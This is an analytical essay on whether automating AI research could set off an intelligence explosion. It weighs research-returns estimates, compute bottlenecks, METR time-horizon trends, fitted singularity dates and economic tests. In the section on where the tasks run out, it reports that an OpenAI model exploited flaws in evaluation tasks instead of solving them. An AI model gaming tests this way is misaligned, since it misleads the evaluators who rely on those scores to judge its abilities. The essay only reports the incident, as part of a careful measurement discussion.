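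Across the whole American economy, research effort grew by an estimated 4.3% a year from 1930 to 2015, doubling about every sixteen years. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which cites this figure, uses a λ of 3/4 and a β of 2.4. That makes r about 0.31, so doubling research effort eventually raises productivity by about a quarter. If AI software behaved like the economy, automating its research would bring a burst of progress and then a long slowdown.

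The ratio is very different for chips. If their density doubled every two years for four decades, it rose about a millionfold, or twenty doublings, while research effort rose eighteenfold, or just over four doublings. That puts r close to 5. Eth and Davidson quote earlier estimates by Davidson of about 7 for computing hardware and 5 for graphics chips between 2006 and 2022, though they think both may be too high. So although Bloom and colleagues showed that β is above zero in nearly every field they examined, that doesn't establish that r is below 1 in any particular field.

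Despite returns that high, chips did not lead to runaway progress. Better chips helped engineers design the next ones, but people still did most of the thinking. An r above 1 produces acceleration only when the improved technology supplies most of the research effort.

### Estimates for AI software

Ho and Whitfill (2025) produced the most widely used estimates for AI in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. They compared growth in the number of papers published in a field, a proxy for research effort, with how fast the computing needed for a given level of performance had fallen. The table compares their results with four others. Ege Erdil and colleagues studied computer chess in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), and Davidson and Thomas Houlden studied computer vision in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*. Tadepalli (2026),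 in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, used the falling cost of running language models as his main measure of progress.

| Estimate | Field | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the running of language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
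| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields | none | 1 to 4 |

Most of the central values are above 1, but most of the ranges include values below it. Ho and Whitfill's 90% interval for computer vision runs from 0.727 to 2.094, so the data are compatible with both progress that fizzles out and runaway progress. Their interval for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, is wider, from 0.38 to 2.71. Only the interval for language models is entirely above 1.

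Chan and colleagues averaged Ho and Whitfill's estimates for the three fields and got the same values as in the delay model, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r = 1.386. They also start from a doubling time of four and a half months. Each doubling then takes 76% as long as the one before, and after about eight and a half doublings, or 17 months, progress is ten times as fast as today.

But a λ of 1.40 is odd, because it means that doubling the number of researchers multiplies the pace by 2.6, whereas duplicated work would make it less than double. Tadepalli shows that when research and technology both grow steadily, only the ratio of λ to β can be estimated from the data, but the speed of the explosion depends on the difference between them. With the same r but a λ of 0.75, each doubling takes 87% as long as the last, and the tenfold speed-up comes after about 30 months.

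Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that counting language papers leaves out relevant work from other fields, such as the computer vision research behind the "residual connections" that language models depend on. So they tried a second measure of research effort, based on OpenAI's staff and computing since 2022. Staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and spending on computing about 3.7-fold, while the efficiency of training tripled. If computing accounts for two-thirds of research effort, these figures give an r of about 0.96. This change of measure halved the central estimate for language models and took it below the threshold.

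The measure of progress matters even more. In Tadepalli's baseline, AI systems become about 2.5 times as efficient each year while the research staff grows about 2.4-fold, and r is the logarithm of the first factor divided by the logarithm of the second. The table combines his staff figure with other published rates of progress.

| Measure of progress | Yearly gain in efficiency | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
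| Improvements that work equally well at any scale, 2012–2023 | 1.1 times | 0.1 |
| Tadepalli's combined estimate | 2.5 times | 1.07 |
| Computing needed for pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3 times | 1.3 |
| Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, which covers recent leading models | 6 times | 2.1 |
| MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) | 16 to 60 times | 3.2 to 4.8 |

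The highest figures measure how efficiently later models match an ability that already exists, and the developers of those models can learn from whoever achieved it first. The lowest figure leaves out every technique that helps only in large models. Neither extreme is a good guide to progress at the frontier, but even the three middle rows range from almost no acceleration to a rapid explosion.

The companies have better data. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic and concluded that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier (AP, 2026). But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the assessors had found most informative. Calculating r from that doubling would also require knowing how much the company's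 staff and computing grew.

### Work that people still do

All of these calculations assume full automation. Chan and colleagues report that in March 2026 AI systems did 1% of Anthropic's research and development with only broad direction from people. By August the share had risen steeply to 26%, but people were still closely involved in most of the work.

Tasks that AI doesn't speed up can limit how much faster the whole project goes. If AI finished nine-tenths of a project instantly and people did the last tenth at their usual speed, the project would go ten times as fast, however clever the AI became. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that making engineers 1.6 times as fast speeds up AI progress by only 15% to 20%, because engineering is one part of research labour, labour is one input to better algorithms, and better algorithms are one source of progress.

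Tadepalli built this into a model that requires both the cost of running AI systems and the share of tasks only people can do to fall fast enough. Meeting one condition doesn't make up for missing the other. Cheap systems that could do only half the job would still be held up by the people doing the rest, and systems that could do nearly all of it would be too few if they stayed expensive.

The second condition looks easier to meet. Tadepalli's central estimate for it is 3.45, where anything above 1 is enough, compared with 1.07 for cost. He drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, and both conditions held in 49% of the draws. He warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, because the share depends on the ranges he chose to cover the published evidence. More usefully, he found that knowing the rate of efficiency gains would remove 45% of the uncertainty, more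 than all the other inputs together.

### Experiments on a fixed number of computers

Nearly all the data on AI software come from years when computing was growing quickly. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a report from Google DeepMind, estimate that each year the computing a dollar buys grows 1.5-fold, spending on computing grows 2.5-fold and the efficiency of algorithms grows threefold, which multiplies to about elevenfold. An explosion driven by software alone would have to start from the threefold growth in algorithmic efficiency.

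The threefold part may depend on computing too, because researchers have to test their ideas. Ho and Whitfill illustrate the possible effect with a standard formula in which research effort is K^(2/3) × L^(1/3), where K is computing for experiments and L is the work of researchers. If K stays fixed, doubling the number of AI researchers raises research effort by only 26%, and every estimate of r falls to a third of its original value. The 1.89 for language models becomes 0.63, and every other central estimate in the table of published values is lower still. Only three ranges still extend above 1: Eth and Davidson's, Davidson and Houlden's, and Ho and Whitfill's for language models.

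That formula is a middle case. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Cheryl Wu worked out how the result depends on whether thinking can replace experiments. If it can do so easily, the original condition, r above 1, applies. If thinking and experiments are complements, like drivers and lorries, a fixed stock of computers limits research effort, however many AI researchers there are. An explosion would then require ideas to get easier to find as technology advanced, in which case human researchers could have set one off by themselves.

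The ceiling may be very high, though, as Davidson argues in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* He uses a formula in which ρ describes how well research labour and compute can replace each other. At ρ = −0.2, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress about thirty times faster. That would fit a decade of progress into four months, at least until diminishing returns slowed it. If the two inputs have equal weight, the maximum speed-up is 2 times at ρ = −1, 32 times at ρ = −0.2 and 1,024 times at ρ = −0.1. Nobody has a good estimate of ρ for AI research, so economic theory can show that a limit exists but not whether its effect would be noticeable.

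Much of the dispute is about whether small experiments are informative about large models. Eth and Davidson note that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing. Better algorithms also let each experiment use less computing, so a fixed stock of computers can run more of them. AI researchers with plenty of time to think could also remove bugs beforehand and stop unpromising runs early. Even so, Eth and Davidson cut their range for r from 1–4 to 0.5–2 to allow for fixed hardware. Chan and colleagues conclude that an explosion is probably impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but that it is unclear whether they must grow that fast.

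Some techniques do need scale. *Mixture of experts*, a design in which only part of a model works on each input, may save little computing in a small model and a great deal in a large one. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) agrees that this makes past progress look better than it would have been with fixed computing, but he thinks the distortion is small because companies probably compare new algorithms with ones that are only months old. In his example, which uses invented numbers, removing the effect of the extra computing lowers a measured gain from about 3.3 times to 2.5 times. On a logarithmic scale that is a reduction of about a quarter, which would lower Ho and Whitfill's computer-vision estimate from 1.26 to 0.96. Many estimates are close to 1, so even a small correction can move them from one side of it to the other.

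*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) treats better algorithms as a result of investment in computing. Its model rules out a software-only singularity by assumption.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Kaplan still called computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two statements are compatible because a company can use a great deal of computing on experiments to work out how to build a model, then train the final version with a modest amount. Kaplan's figures weaken the view that progress comes mainly from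 ever larger training runs, but they don't show how fast algorithms would improve if the computing available for research stopped growing.

### Training runs, factories and laboratories

Even large returns per round can't make the curve vertical if the rounds stop getting shorter, as Ord's theorem and the delay result showed. Training is the longest step today. A run for a leading model can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues.

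Eth and Davidson reply that companies choose how long a training run lasts. They can use a gain in efficiency to train a better model, shorten the run or do some of each. If algorithms became thirty times as efficient, a company could cut a two-month run to about twenty days and still have a tenfold gain left for the model itself. When progress is fast, the company would have a strong reason to shorten its runs, because a model that took months to train would be out of date on the day it was finished. Eth and Davidson conclude that retraining would probably delay an explosion but not prevent it.

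If every round brought the same thirtyfold gain, the runs would take 60 days, 20 days, a week and so on, for a total of 90 days. The sixth run would take six hours and require algorithms 24 million times as efficient as those at the start. Even a short run also involves many steps that have to happen in order. The reply is convincing for the first few cuts, but it gives much less reason to think that runs could keep shrinking towards zero.

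Training an existing model further, or giving it better tools and instructions, takes less time than a full training run, but Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how much such changes can improve a model.

Chips improve more slowly than software because a new chip needs a design, a factory and often new machinery for the factory, which together take years. Most analyses of a fast explosion therefore leave hardware out, but over a longer period better hardware could strengthen the loop considerably. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), Davidson, Basil Halperin, Houlden and Anton Korinek study how progress in one technology speeds up research in others. As Chan and colleagues summarise the paper, fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could in principle trigger an explosion even if some tasks remain hard to automate.

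Software and chips can sustain accelerating progress together even if neither could alone. In a simplified case, the number of AI researchers depends on the quality of software multiplied by the quality of chips, and these researchers improve both. Progress then accelerates if the two values of r sum to more than 1. Software with an r of 0.6 would slow down on its own, as would hardware with an r of 0.5, but together they reach 1.1. Historical estimates put r for chips at about 5, so the combined loop would easily pass the threshold if AI systems did all the research. Its pace would still depend on how quickly people or robots could build factories.

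Outside computing, many improvements depend on physical tests that take time. A drug trial has to last long enough for the disease to respond, and a new material has to survive years of use. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that a huge supply of AI researchers would still help, because they could reanalyse old data, direct people to run more experiments in parallel and later hand the work to robots. Running a thousand trials at once could greatly increase what people learn in a year, although each trial would still take as long as before.

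### Thorstad and Lambert

The philosopher David Thorstad gives the broadest case against the fourth premise in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). Machines would become vastly more intelligent than people only if growth were fast enough for long enough, which he argues is a very strong assumption that needs strong evidence. He cites three things as evidence against it: the findings of Bloom and colleagues, the tendency of one slow step to hold up a whole process, and the physical limits on computing. He adds that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in tasks such as chess, much as Vinge's half-joking law about software implies. Genewein and colleagues also call sustained hyperbolic growth a strong assumption, citing Thorstad.

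What the chess example shows depends on the scale used to measure playing strength. Every extra 400 rating points multiplies a player's expected odds of winning by ten, so a steady rise in rating is exponential growth in the odds. No one knows which scale would be right for research ability, which is a problem for believers in an explosion as well as for Thorstad.

Diminishing returns are a better argument, but the returns ratio already includes them. A defender can accept all of Bloom and colleagues' findings and still expect acceleration if r is above 1. The defender also doesn't need growth to continue forever. In the calculation by Chan and colleagues, progress becomes ten times faster by the time software has improved about 360-fold. Researchers have managed gains of that size before. One study that Tadepalli cites found a 6,930-fold gain in language models' efficiency between 2012 and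 2023, although most of it came from techniques that work best at large scale. Thorstad's scepticism is therefore much stronger against an open-ended explosion than against a year or two of very fast progress.

In Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, Nathan Lambert draws on his experience training open language models to dispute *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI makes research first twice and eventually hundreds of times as productive. Lambert thinks AI systems will be good at problems with a clear score, such as making a program run faster, but other parts of research involve reading through data, developing intuitions and gambling on large experiments. He recalls that a small set of instructions for the model Tülu 3 unexpectedly improved its mathematics, which he describes as a lucky find that steady optimisation would not have produced. He also thinks that many advances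 come from new data instead of new ideas, and that steep rises in benchmark scores partly reflect companies training for the tests.

In 2025 Lambert could also ask why AI systems that had read nearly everything had made no discoveries. That argument no longer holds, since AI has produced a proof about the equations of fluid flow and another that settles a conjecture about quantum computers, both listed by Genewein and colleagues. But proofs are easy to check, so they are weak evidence of the messy judgement Lambert had in mind. Chan and colleagues cite a more relevant finding, that AI systems sometimes predict better than human experts which research ideas will work. The same paper notes that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days.

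Lambert's economic argument is harder to answer. He reasons that if a little more computing for research set off rapid progress, companies would not use so much of it to serve customers. Meta had about 400,000 graphics chips and trained Llama 3 on 16,000 of them. But a company may serve customers because it needs the revenue, and the best use of its computers could change once AI systems can do research by themselves. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about ten trillion tokens, or pieces of text, a day. If an AI researcher needs 500,000 tokens for a day's work, OpenAI could run twenty million of them. Switching all this capacity to research would leave none for OpenAI's customers, and the twenty million AI researchers would have to share whatever computers remained for their experiments.

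## What measurements of AI progress show about the curve

Researchers estimate r to try to predict acceleration from its causes. A more direct approach is to measure AI systems released on different dates and check whether the time their abilities take to double keeps shrinking, as it would on a hyperbola, or stays constant, as it would on an exponential.

By this test, AI progress sped up around 2024. Most measurements since then fit a new, faster exponential better than a hyperbola, but they cover too few doublings to rule out a gradual acceleration.

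### Time horizons

The best-known measurements come from METR. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) proposed a scale based on human working time. METR's researchers timed skilled people on software and research tasks, then gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it has a 50% chance of completing. The model may need only a few minutes for a task that takes a person five hours.

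Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the calculation. METR ran each model about eight times on each task, then fitted a logistic curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. The curve can be written as

p = 1/(1 + (T/h)^s)

where p is the chance of success, T is the human time, h is the 50% time horizon and s describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When T equals h, p is one half. If s is 1, a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours has an 80% horizon of ten hours and a 99% horizon of only 24 minutes.

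METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives doubling times for three periods, using both the original tasks and a larger, corrected set. For models from before 2023, METR kept the original estimates.

| Models released | Doubling time, original 170 tasks | Doubling time, revised 228 tasks | Yearly growth, revised tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9 times |
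| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

Recent models clearly improved faster, but the measured speed also depends on the choice of tasks. The revision lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the one for GPT-5 by 55%. It also shortened the measured doubling time since 2023 by a fifth, although the models themselves hadn't changed.

On 20 November 2026 METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added much longer tasks that made it possible to measure more of what the latest models can do. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. That doubling time of about 110 days, or tenfold growth a year, is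 much faster than the long-run trend but slower than the 89 days METR had measured in January. If the horizon were growing hyperbolically, the doubling time should have kept falling.

### A singularity in October

The horizons of individual models show how easily a hyperbola can appear in such data. The table uses METR's revised estimates for the first three models and counts Astra's working week as 40 hours. The 12-hour figure for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

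| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | Months per doubling since the model above |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 5.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 3.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 2.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | July to September 2026 | about 40 hours | 3 to 4.5 |

In March 2026 the doubling times were 5.7, 3.7 and 2.1 months, which gave a forecaster good reason to suspect a hyperbola. The curve C/(t* − t)^n that passes exactly through GPT-4, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 becomes infinite in late October 2026. It also fits Claude 3.7 Sonnet fairly closely, giving 45 minutes compared with the measured hour.

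By early July the same curve gives a horizon of more than 200 hours, five times what METR later found for Astra. Replacing Opus 4.6 with Astra in the fit moves the predicted singularity to between autumn 2027 and spring 2030, depending on Astra's release date. A forecaster who fits a hyperbola to data that follow a different curve should expect the date to slip like this, by at least a year after one new model.

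An exponential fits better. If the horizon starts from Opus 4.5 and doubles every 89 days, it reaches 31 hours in early July and 59 hours in late September, and Astra's 40 hours falls between them. This comparison isn't entirely fair, because METR measured Astra on a different set of tasks. A hyperbola that ends around 2029 could also fit all these points with only moderate errors, but the dramatic curve that seemed to fit in March no longer does.

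The burst of progress in 2024 may be partly an effect of measuring progress by how long tasks take humans. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that every tenfold rise in human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Fithian found that tasks that take humans thirty minutes are barely harder for AI systems than tasks that take two. Raising the time horizon from three minutes to thirty is therefore much easier than raising it from thirty minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains.

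GPT-4o, released in May 2024, had a horizon of about five minutes on the revised tasks. Nine months later, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached an hour. The horizon doubled in under three months on average, but for much of that time the models were in the part of the scale where doublings are easier. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Astra, where the scale is more even, each doubling took between 3.1 and 3.6 months. Growth over that period was fairly steady and exponential, about twice as fast as the trend from 2019 to 2025.

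### Where the tasks run out

Time horizon estimates become less reliable as models approach the longest tasks. Of the 228 tasks in the revised set, 31 take a person at least eight hours, but METR had timed people on only five of those and estimated the times for the rest. Five tasks take sixteen hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. A few lucky or unlucky results can therefore change a top model's estimate a lot. Cotra, who works at METR, gives a 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 of 5.3 to 66 hours. If its horizon had been ten hours instead of twelve, the October date for the singularity would have moved to May 2027.

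Cheating caused an even bigger problem in June, when METR could not produce a reliable figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model exploited flaws in some tasks instead of solving them. Its horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it excluded those runs, and over 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. At one doubling every 3.6 months, going from the lowest figure to the highest would take more than sixteen months.

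Errors in timing people matter less for the shape of the curve. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with more realistic uncertainty about how long each task takes. A consistent error in the human times could raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. Multiplying every horizon by the same number moves the trend line up or down on a log scale without changing its slope. The slope would change if METR gave the hardest tasks to its fastest workers, which ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check.

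A more serious objection, from the writer and technologist Ramez Naam, is that the horizons are a poor guide to ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style estimates with data that OpenAI and Google released about AI use inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, the METR-style horizon was 33 times OpenAI's internal one for the same model and 41 times Google's. For the best models at the start of September, he estimated a METR-style horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure of about twelve minutes. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the METR trend.

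The two kinds of data measure slightly different things. Benchmark designers choose tasks that someone can finish and a computer can mark. Requests in a real company can be vague or impossible, an objection that Naam discusses. If nobody could meet one request in five, even a perfect system would succeed at most 80% of the time, and its 80% horizon would be meaningless. Still, slower growth inside OpenAI is evidence against reading METR's curve as a measure of how fast research is being automated.

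### Epoch's index and tests of judgement

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks so that it does not depend on one set of tasks. Its statistical model assigns each AI system an ability and each benchmark a difficulty, and assumes that the gap between them determines the score. When the best systems have nearly solved an old benchmark, harder ones can extend the scale. On a given benchmark, each extra point of ability multiplies the odds of success by the same factor. Linear growth on the index can therefore correspond to exponential growth in time horizons.

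METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed is based on this kind of index. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the interval as 1.3 to 3 times the rate from March 2024 to October 2025, and reports that AI's contribution to research probably explains most of the increase. The slowdown in METR's time horizons covers much of the same period, so the two measures lead to different conclusions about whether progress is still accelerating. The index includes unreleased Anthropic models, while the time horizons cover public models from several companies.

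The index data could also describe a single jump followed by a more modest acceleration. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart with a one-time rise when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models and a slope 1.63 times as steep afterwards, which fits the points well. METR wrote that much of the evidence it could not publish had several plausible interpretations. A year of data can't show whether the rate will rise again when it is consistent with anything from a 30% speed-up to a threefold one. There is similar uncertainty about world output, where Hanson's separate growth modes and a smooth hyperbola can both fit the same few points.

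Neither measure isolates the skill that matters most for the feedback loop, deciding what to try next. METR's November update included tasks that require this kind of judgement, and models fell short on them. When METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A likely reason is that reinforcement learning has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. It is harder to apply to work such as choosing a research direction, where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. If models improve quickly at checkable tasks and slowly at judgement, a curve based on checkable tasks will overstate how soon they can take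 over research.

### A singularity on a Tuesday

Pedersen (2026), in *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, fitted hyperbolas to five measures of AI progress and calculated that the singularity would occur in 2034, with a countdown precise to the millisecond. The essay is partly a joke, but its method is clear enough to check. The measures were scores on MMLU (a multiple-choice exam for language models), the amount of text a dollar buys, the time between major releases, the share of code written by GitHub's Copilot, and the number of research papers about "emergent" behaviour in AI in the previous twelve months.

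For each measure, Pedersen tried a range of singularity dates and looked for the one that fit best. A hyperbola whose singularity is very far away is almost a straight line, so if the fit kept improving as the date moved further into the future, he concluded that the measure was growing in a straight line and had no singularity. Four of the five measures behaved this way. Only the count of papers had a best date, so the Tuesday in 2034 comes from that measure alone. When Pedersen corrected three MMLU scores after a reader found errors in them, the date did not change.

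He concluded that "human attention, not machine capability" was going hyperbolic. In his account, researchers were writing about surprising AI behaviour at an accelerating rate while the machines improved steadily. This is a good warning about forecasts that combine several curves, since one odd curve may determine the predicted date. But his test can't establish that attention was growing hyperbolically or that capability wasn't.

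Pedersen compared the hyperbola only with a straight line. An exponential also curves upward, so the test would give a finite singularity date even for a quantity growing by a constant percentage. For steady growth at a rate g, the best-fitting hyperbola has its singularity roughly 2/g years after the middle of the data, or about ten years at 20% a year. The count of papers may be growing hyperbolically, but a finite best-fit date isn't enough to show it.

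The straight lines also result partly from the scales. Pedersen took the logarithm of the text a dollar buys before fitting it, so a straight line there means the amount itself is growing exponentially. MMLU scores can't exceed 100%, so they can't follow a hyperbola for long, however quickly the models improve. The Copilot series had only two points, and many different curves can pass through two points.

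### When infinity means no mistakes

The opposite problem is a measure that reaches infinity while nothing extraordinary happens. Ord illustrates it with the mean time between failures, which engineers use to rate machines. Suppose an AI system has a 10% chance of making a serious mistake in each hour of work, and developers reduce that chance by two percentage points a year.

| Year | Chance of failure per hour | Mean time between failures |
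|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10 hours |
| 1 | 8% | 12.5 hours |
| 2 | 6% | 16.7 hours |
| 3 | 4% | 25 hours |
| 4 | 2% | 50 hours |
| 5 | 0% | infinite |

The last column follows 50/(5 − t), an exact hyperbola with a singularity in year 5. The same machine's chance of failure falls in a straight line and reaches zero in year 5, when the machine stops making mistakes. Ord borrows a term from physics and calls the singularity in the last column a *coordinate singularity*, one that disappears when the measure changes.

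Similarly, a model that succeeded at every task of the kind METR uses, however long, would have an infinite time horizon. It could still be bad at learning from experience or thinking of new ideas, and another system might solve much harder problems with less computation. The feedback loop would not become infinitely fast either, because the horizon measures the length of the tasks a model can handle, not how quickly it works. So even a perfect hyperbola on METR's chart would not establish that an intelligence explosion was under way.

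Whether growth is exponential also depends on the scale. When a chess program's rating rises steadily, its odds of winning grow exponentially. Ord points out that neither description is more correct, and that researchers have no agreed scale for general intelligence. One paper may therefore report "linear" progress and another "exponential" progress from the same results.

A true singularity is harder to remove by changing the scale. If a quantity becomes infinite on a certain date, its logarithm does too, so switching between chess ratings and odds can't create or remove a singularity. That takes a more drastic change, such as replacing the time between failures with a percentage that can't exceed 100. A forecaster who finds a hyperbola should therefore check whether the chosen scale turns a natural limit into infinity.

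### How long it takes to notice

Li and colleagues worked out how soon anyone could tell that progress was accelerating, assuming that it really was and that the measure was sound. In their model, improvements arrive at random, and each one makes the next arrive sooner on average. An idealized observer sees each improvement the moment it arrives, knows the starting pace and knows exactly how much faster progress would be if it were accelerating. The observer must decide between steady growth and acceleration with at most a 5% chance of error either way.

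The table shows how many improvements the observer needs, with the same illustrative values as in the delay model.

| Size of each improvement | Improvements needed | Average wait for them | Expected time left, as a share of the original | Average time left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 months | 60% | 10 months |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 months | 33% | 5.6 months |
| Doubling | 9 | 17.3 months | 9% | 1.7 months |
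| Tenfold | 5 | 24.9 months | 1% | 8 days |

When each improvement doubles capability, the wait for the next one shrinks by an average of 24%. This trend is hard to spot at first because individual waits vary so much that one may be twice the average and the next a tenth of it. It stands out only after nine doublings, when about 9% of the expected time to the singularity is left. The trend becomes visible earlier if progress comes in many small improvements, because the randomness averages out.

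Real observers have a harder job because they don't know the starting pace, and they see model releases and benchmark scores instead of the improvements themselves. Li and colleagues suspect that not knowing the starting pace would raise the number of improvements needed by about 60%, though they have not proved it. But someone inside a company may know things that can't be inferred from any sequence of dates, such as how much of the research AI systems are doing.

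METR's time horizon has doubled a little over five times since early 2025. A doubled time horizon doesn't mean the model has become twice as good, so the comparison is rough. But if even an ideal observer needs nine doublings, it is not surprising that the published data don't settle the question. The steady doubling time over this period is good evidence against a sudden explosion and weak evidence against a gradual one.

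### Nordhaus's tests

The economist William Nordhaus looked for acceleration in national accounts instead of AI systems. His paper *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, circulated in 2015 and published in 2021, asks what the statistics would show if computing were about to make the whole economy grow much faster. His answer depends on how easily computing can replace other things.

Suppose the price of computing halves. If buyers respond by using three times as much, their spending on it rises by half. If this keeps happening, computing will take up almost all spending, and the economy will eventually grow about as fast as computing does. If buyers use only one and a half times as much, their spending on it falls by a quarter. If that keeps happening, computing will become a small part of the economy, as farming has in rich countries even though farmers produce far more than they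 used to. Even infinitely cheap computing would then bring a limited gain.

Nordhaus turned this reasoning into tests. Before a singularity, information should make up a growing share of spending, and computers and software a growing share of the capital stock. Capital's share of income should also rise as machines replace workers, and productivity growth should accelerate. Most of the tests were negative. Capital's share of income and the share of computers and software in the capital stock were rising, but so slowly that the singularity would be about a century away if the trends continued.

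All of his data predate ChatGPT, and AI may since have changed at least one of the trends. According to Pedersen, AI-related companies accounted for 90% of the growth in capital spending in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, between ChatGPT's launch and early 2026. If most of that money is spent on computers, it should raise the share of information capital, though faster productivity growth would be a more convincing sign.

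Building data centres also raises output, but by less than the amount spent, because some of the money goes on imports. If a company spends $100 million on a data centre and $70 million of that buys chips made abroad, domestic output rises by only $30 million. This increase comes from constructing the buildings and buying the machines, and would appear even if the AI were useless, so it is not a sign of Nordhaus's singularity.

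### Fast research in a slow economy

AI research could be speeding up while economic output barely moves, mainly because the research is a tiny part of the economy. If it accounts for 0.2% of all spending, doubling its productivity directly adds about 0.2% to output. Any larger effect has to come from how people use the results.

Faster research also speeds up AI's improvement before it makes AI more useful. Suppose, for illustration, that each year of AI progress at the old pace eventually adds 0.3% to output, in an economy that grows by 2% a year. If progress doubles in speed, growth rises to 2.3%. Statisticians often revise their growth figures by more than 0.3 percentage points, so an acceleration that startles researchers inside a laboratory could be invisible in the national accounts for years.

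Adoption takes time too. The first electric power stations opened in the 1880s, but the economic historian Paul David showed that American factories gained most of the benefit only in the 1920s, after owners had rebuilt them around many small motors instead of one large steam engine. A firm that adopts AI may have to change who does what, and its customers, suppliers and regulators may not change at the same speed. Even if a lawyer can draft a contract in a minute, the deal still takes three weeks if the other side needs that long to approve it.

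Economic output is therefore a poor early warning of an explosion in AI research. Neither weak growth nor the data-centre boom shows whether research is accelerating. Weak growth does count against the stronger claim that the singularity has already arrived for society as a whole. An economy growing at 2% a year takes 35 years to double, whereas METR's time horizon now doubles more than three times a year.
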